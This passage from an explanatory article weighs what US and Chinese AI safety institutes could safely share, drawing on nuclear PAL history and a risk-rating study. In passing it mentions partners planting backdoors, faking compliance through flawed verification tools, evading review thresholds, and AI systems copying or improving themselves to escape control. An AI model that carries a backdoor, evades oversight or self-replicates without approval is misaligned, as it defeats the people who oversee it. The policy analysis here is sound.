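The US sanctions on BAAI are a problem for CnAISDA as a whole because BAAI is one of its founding members. Before sending CnAISDA a test, the US institute would need to know which members would receive it. Naming Shanghai AI Laboratory as the only recipient would reduce the legal risk only if the laboratory agreed not to share the test with the other members. The sanctions also have a drawback for safety, since BAAI's staff may find faults that Americans would want to know about.

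### The precedent of the nuclear locks

RAND's main historical example is the *permissive action link*, or PAL, a device that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless somebody enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy these devices for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent, or would send, to NATO commands, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). This included weapons for both American and allied forces. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the reasons for the locks included fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

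The United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans, so they had an interest in better Soviet locks. Bucknall and colleagues add that early PALs were simple enough for Americans to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. RAND instead stresses that experts from the two countries had dealt with each other before.

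RAND says that the lack of such a history hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, although other circumstances tended to favor it. It concludes that Americans should get to know Chinese AI experts now if they may need to cooperate with them later. It also reports that American officials feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it had better control over them. This version of the seatbelt argument seems to have influenced a real decision.

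Press reports from 2007 confirm the refusal to Pakistan but suggest a further reason. *No PALs For Paks* (2007), a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, quotes the New York Times on a debate within the Bush administration after the attacks of September 2001. The administration decided that it couldn't share PALs with Pakistan, although the United States had previously helped France and Russia with delicate points of nuclear security. Some officials thought Pakistan might learn too much about American weapons, according to the NZ Herald's summary of the Times report. The United States gave Pakistan other kinds of help instead.

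So the Pakistani case has at least three explanations: too little previous contact, fear of higher readiness, and fear of exposing American secrets. For AI, more meetings would help with the first problem but do little about the other two.

RAND's short account also makes the Chinese case sound simpler than it is. According to a history of US-China nuclear diplomacy from AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, China's nuclear weapons establishment once welcomed Americans into its most sensitive facilities and worked with them on security, nonproliferation and arms control. RAND could still be right if these contacts came too late or left out the people who would have had to agree on PALs. The Soviet example also has a weakness as a model, because Kennedy's order concerns weapons in NATO and can't confirm how much the Americans told Moscow.

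The comparison with nuclear weapons is most useful for asking whether a safeguard can be shared without sharing the technology it protects. An American could explain the idea of a permissive action link (PAL), a coded switch that locks a nuclear weapon, without explaining how the bomb works. AI safeguards are often harder to separate from the model, because developers train many of them into the same weights that hold its abilities. But engineers can explain some safeguards, such as sealing a test environment, keeping logs that nobody can alter, or filtering dangerous questions before they reach a model, without saying much about how to build the model. And if early PALs were easy to share because they were simple, that is a reason to discuss AI safeguards soon, before they become as complicated and secret as the systems they protect.

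### Which subjects suit rivals

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers that includes two from RAND, looked more closely at what rivals could work on together. They divide cooperation into *coordination*, in which each side pursues a common goal on its own, and *collaboration*, in which the sides do the work jointly. Coordination usually involves less access to the other side's people and systems.

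They distinguish four risks. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, which would trouble a country that wanted to keep any improvement to itself. It could help one rival catch up with the other. It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. And it could let a partner with bad intentions do harm directly, for instance by planting a backdoor. The first two risks are distinct because a finding that helps both countries equally would advance the frontier without changing who is ahead.

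They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
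| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

*Verification* means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model or whether it used a particular set of data. This differs from an evaluation, which looks for things nobody has claimed yet. The two sides can agree beforehand on what the checker may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is a hidden flaw in the verification tools that lets one side fake compliance. Developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws would reduce this danger.

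*Protocols* are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a standard for reporting incidents. They get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly write down what both sides already know. *Infrastructure* means shared tools, from testing software to a joint computing cluster. A cluster could be used to train a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one, while general testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, reveals little.

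The paper finds verification and protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. It doesn't advise against the other two, and rates their risks as moderate at worst. Evaluations would be safer if the partners focused on a subject such as false or biased answers, or studied how to make tests more reliable in general.

These ratings are expert judgments, not measurements. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the paper covers what the West might lose more fully than what China might lose. The paper also deliberately doesn't compare the benefits of working together in each area, so its ratings favor subjects where there is little to learn. For example, two teams that write down what both already know can't leak or discover much. They can still agree on what to do in an emergency, which may be more valuable than a discovery.

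The findings are a little inconvenient for the two institutes, because evaluations are their natural common subject. Work on verification would address the complaint of Sacks and others that America can't check what China does, but it would need specialists in chips and cryptography, and neither CnAISDA nor the US institute is known mainly for verification. If the institutes keep to evaluations, the ratings suggest starting with methods and harmless subjects and leaving weapons until later.

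RAND and Bucknall's group both see value in protocols, but RAND would rather avoid technical work, while Bucknall's group would allow it in carefully chosen areas. They differ partly because RAND warns about safety technology in general and Bucknall's group considers its parts separately. The group's approach seems more useful to someone deciding whether to send a particular file.

### The case for sharing anyway

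Much safety research is already public, which is the simplest reply to all these worries. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest foreign partner, though most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Forbidding the US institute to discuss a method protects nothing if American professors have already published it with Chinese co-authors.

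Knowledge has also moved in both directions. In 2015, Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced *deep residual networks*, a design that made it possible to train much larger models and became important worldwide. But this history also supports the skeptics. Bucknall and colleagues report that American joint ventures considerably strengthened Chinese industry, with chips as their main example.

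The nuclear record can also be read both ways. Many Americans believe that China built its weapons mainly by copying and theft. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argues in a July 2026 history for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that this belief underestimates China's capacity for independent innovation. He also credits cooperation with helping China become a responsible nuclear power. According to AFSA's history, American technology is still present throughout China's civilian reactors, and China got it through formal collaboration. Supporters of exchanges will see this as making reactors safer, while skeptics will see a large transfer of technology that required no espionage.

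China may soon discover unpublished methods by itself, which is a reason to worry less about sharing them. RAND takes this argument seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, since a lead of a few months could still be valuable, especially if progress speeds up. RAND's point is fair for methods that make models more capable. But if a method mainly makes models safer, the delay is a reason to share it, because Chinese developers would release models without it in the meantime.

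Probably the most important reply is that unsafe Chinese systems endanger people outside China too. Bucknall and colleagues think a country could sensibly give a rival a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying or improving themselves without approval, provided that sharing it reveals no commercial or military secrets. The United States once used the same reasoning to justify explaining nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union. The reasoning is weaker for techniques that make a model obey its owner, because the owner may be dangerous.

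These replies cover most of what RAND suggests for a start, including risk management, red lines and the experience of running a safety institute, but not working cyber tests, records of attacks or unreleased models. Hardly anything would be worth stealing from a conversation in which each country only describes how it sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system, which Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA is the most realistic goal.

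### What China fears from an exchange

Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about sharing. If Shanghai AI Laboratory told the US institute about a weakness in a Chinese model before the developer had fixed it, American intelligence agencies might find out. The US institute's mandate includes working with these agencies, and some of them would be interested in the weakness. In September 2026, American researchers used AI to expose a flaw in WeChat, an app that more than 800 million people in China use, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether the Americans would report the next flaw or keep it to themselves.

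Information about how a company trained its model is sensitive too. It could reveal which chips the company used, or give Washington evidence for an accusation of distillation. The US institute couldn't easily promise that the information wouldn't be used against the company, because the institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List. A Chinese tester who spoke too freely could inadvertently help get a Chinese company sanctioned.

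Beijing's response to September's calls for a slowdown showed a larger fear, that safety talk is a form of containment. American advocates of a slowdown have sometimes supported this reading. CBS News quotes Dario Amodei, who called for cooperation on safety but also wanted "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global governance of AI. A Chinese engineer could reasonably wonder whether a safety exchange with Americans is meant to serve both of Amodei's aims.

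Some Americans, in turn, suspect China of using safety concerns to slow the United States. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, who thinks Beijing would be happy to watch Washington "scare America into slowing itself down". So both countries have politicians who think the other side uses safety to gain an advantage. Critics of either government could harm even an exchange about test methods by describing it as part of such a plan.

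China may also expect to gain less than the Americans assume. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also quoted in The Week, says Chinese companies have limited computing power and therefore think AI that escapes control by improving itself is still a long way off. He thinks Beijing worries more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. Chinese testers who believed loss of control was far off would see little reason to trade secrets for American research on it. But TC260's latest framework suggests that at least some Chinese officials have become more concerned.

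Chinese attitudes aren't uniformly hostile. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, according to the Associated Press. But because China has its own fears, the safeguards have to protect both sides. A rule that let American testers examine a Chinese model without ever describing their tests would satisfy Washington, but China would have no reason to accept it.

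### What to share, and with what protection

Most safeguards are ordinary precautions, such as removing names or waiting to share a flaw until the developer has fixed it. The most interesting technical one is a *secure enclave*, a sealed computing environment. One side puts in a model, the other puts in its test questions, and only the score comes out. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that this can keep the questions private. If it proves reliable enough for rivals to use, the institutes could run even fairly sensitive tests without handing them over. Both sides would still have to trust the enclave, so neither could build it alone.

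The ratings of benefit and danger below are a judgment that draws on the arguments above:

| Information | Benefit | Danger | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and incident formats | Quicker and clearer warnings | Very low, though either side may push wording that suits it | Publish the drafts and leave out military cases |
| Risk management procedures | Each side can copy what works | Low, unless they describe a company's defenses | Discuss the rules without names or security details |
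| Methods of safety training | Models that misbehave less often | Moderate: better censorship, more useful models, bolder use | Begin with published work and share general approaches |
| Reports of failures | Both sides can look for the same fault | Moderate: they may reveal an unfixed flaw or a new ability | Fix the flaw first, then send a short account |
| Tests for cyber or weapons skills | Results that the two sides can compare | High: someone can train a model on them | Use a secure enclave, or share only harmless sample tasks |
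| Records of test runs | They explain why two teams got different scores | Low for open-weight models, high for closed ones | Limit the exchange to released open-weight models |
| Thresholds for government review | A shared idea of when to worry | High: evasion, and hints about cyber operations | Agree on broad levels and keep the exact numbers secret |
| Unpublished interpretability findings | They may help expose deceptive models | Hard to predict: a few could lead to cheaper designs | Have an expert in model design review each one first |
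| Verification tools | Each side can check some of the other's claims | Low to moderate: backdoors, and what inspectors see on site | Develop the tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Access to unreleased models | Time to fix a danger before release | Very high: copying, theft and loss of a lead | Test them at home, report only the result, and never send weights |
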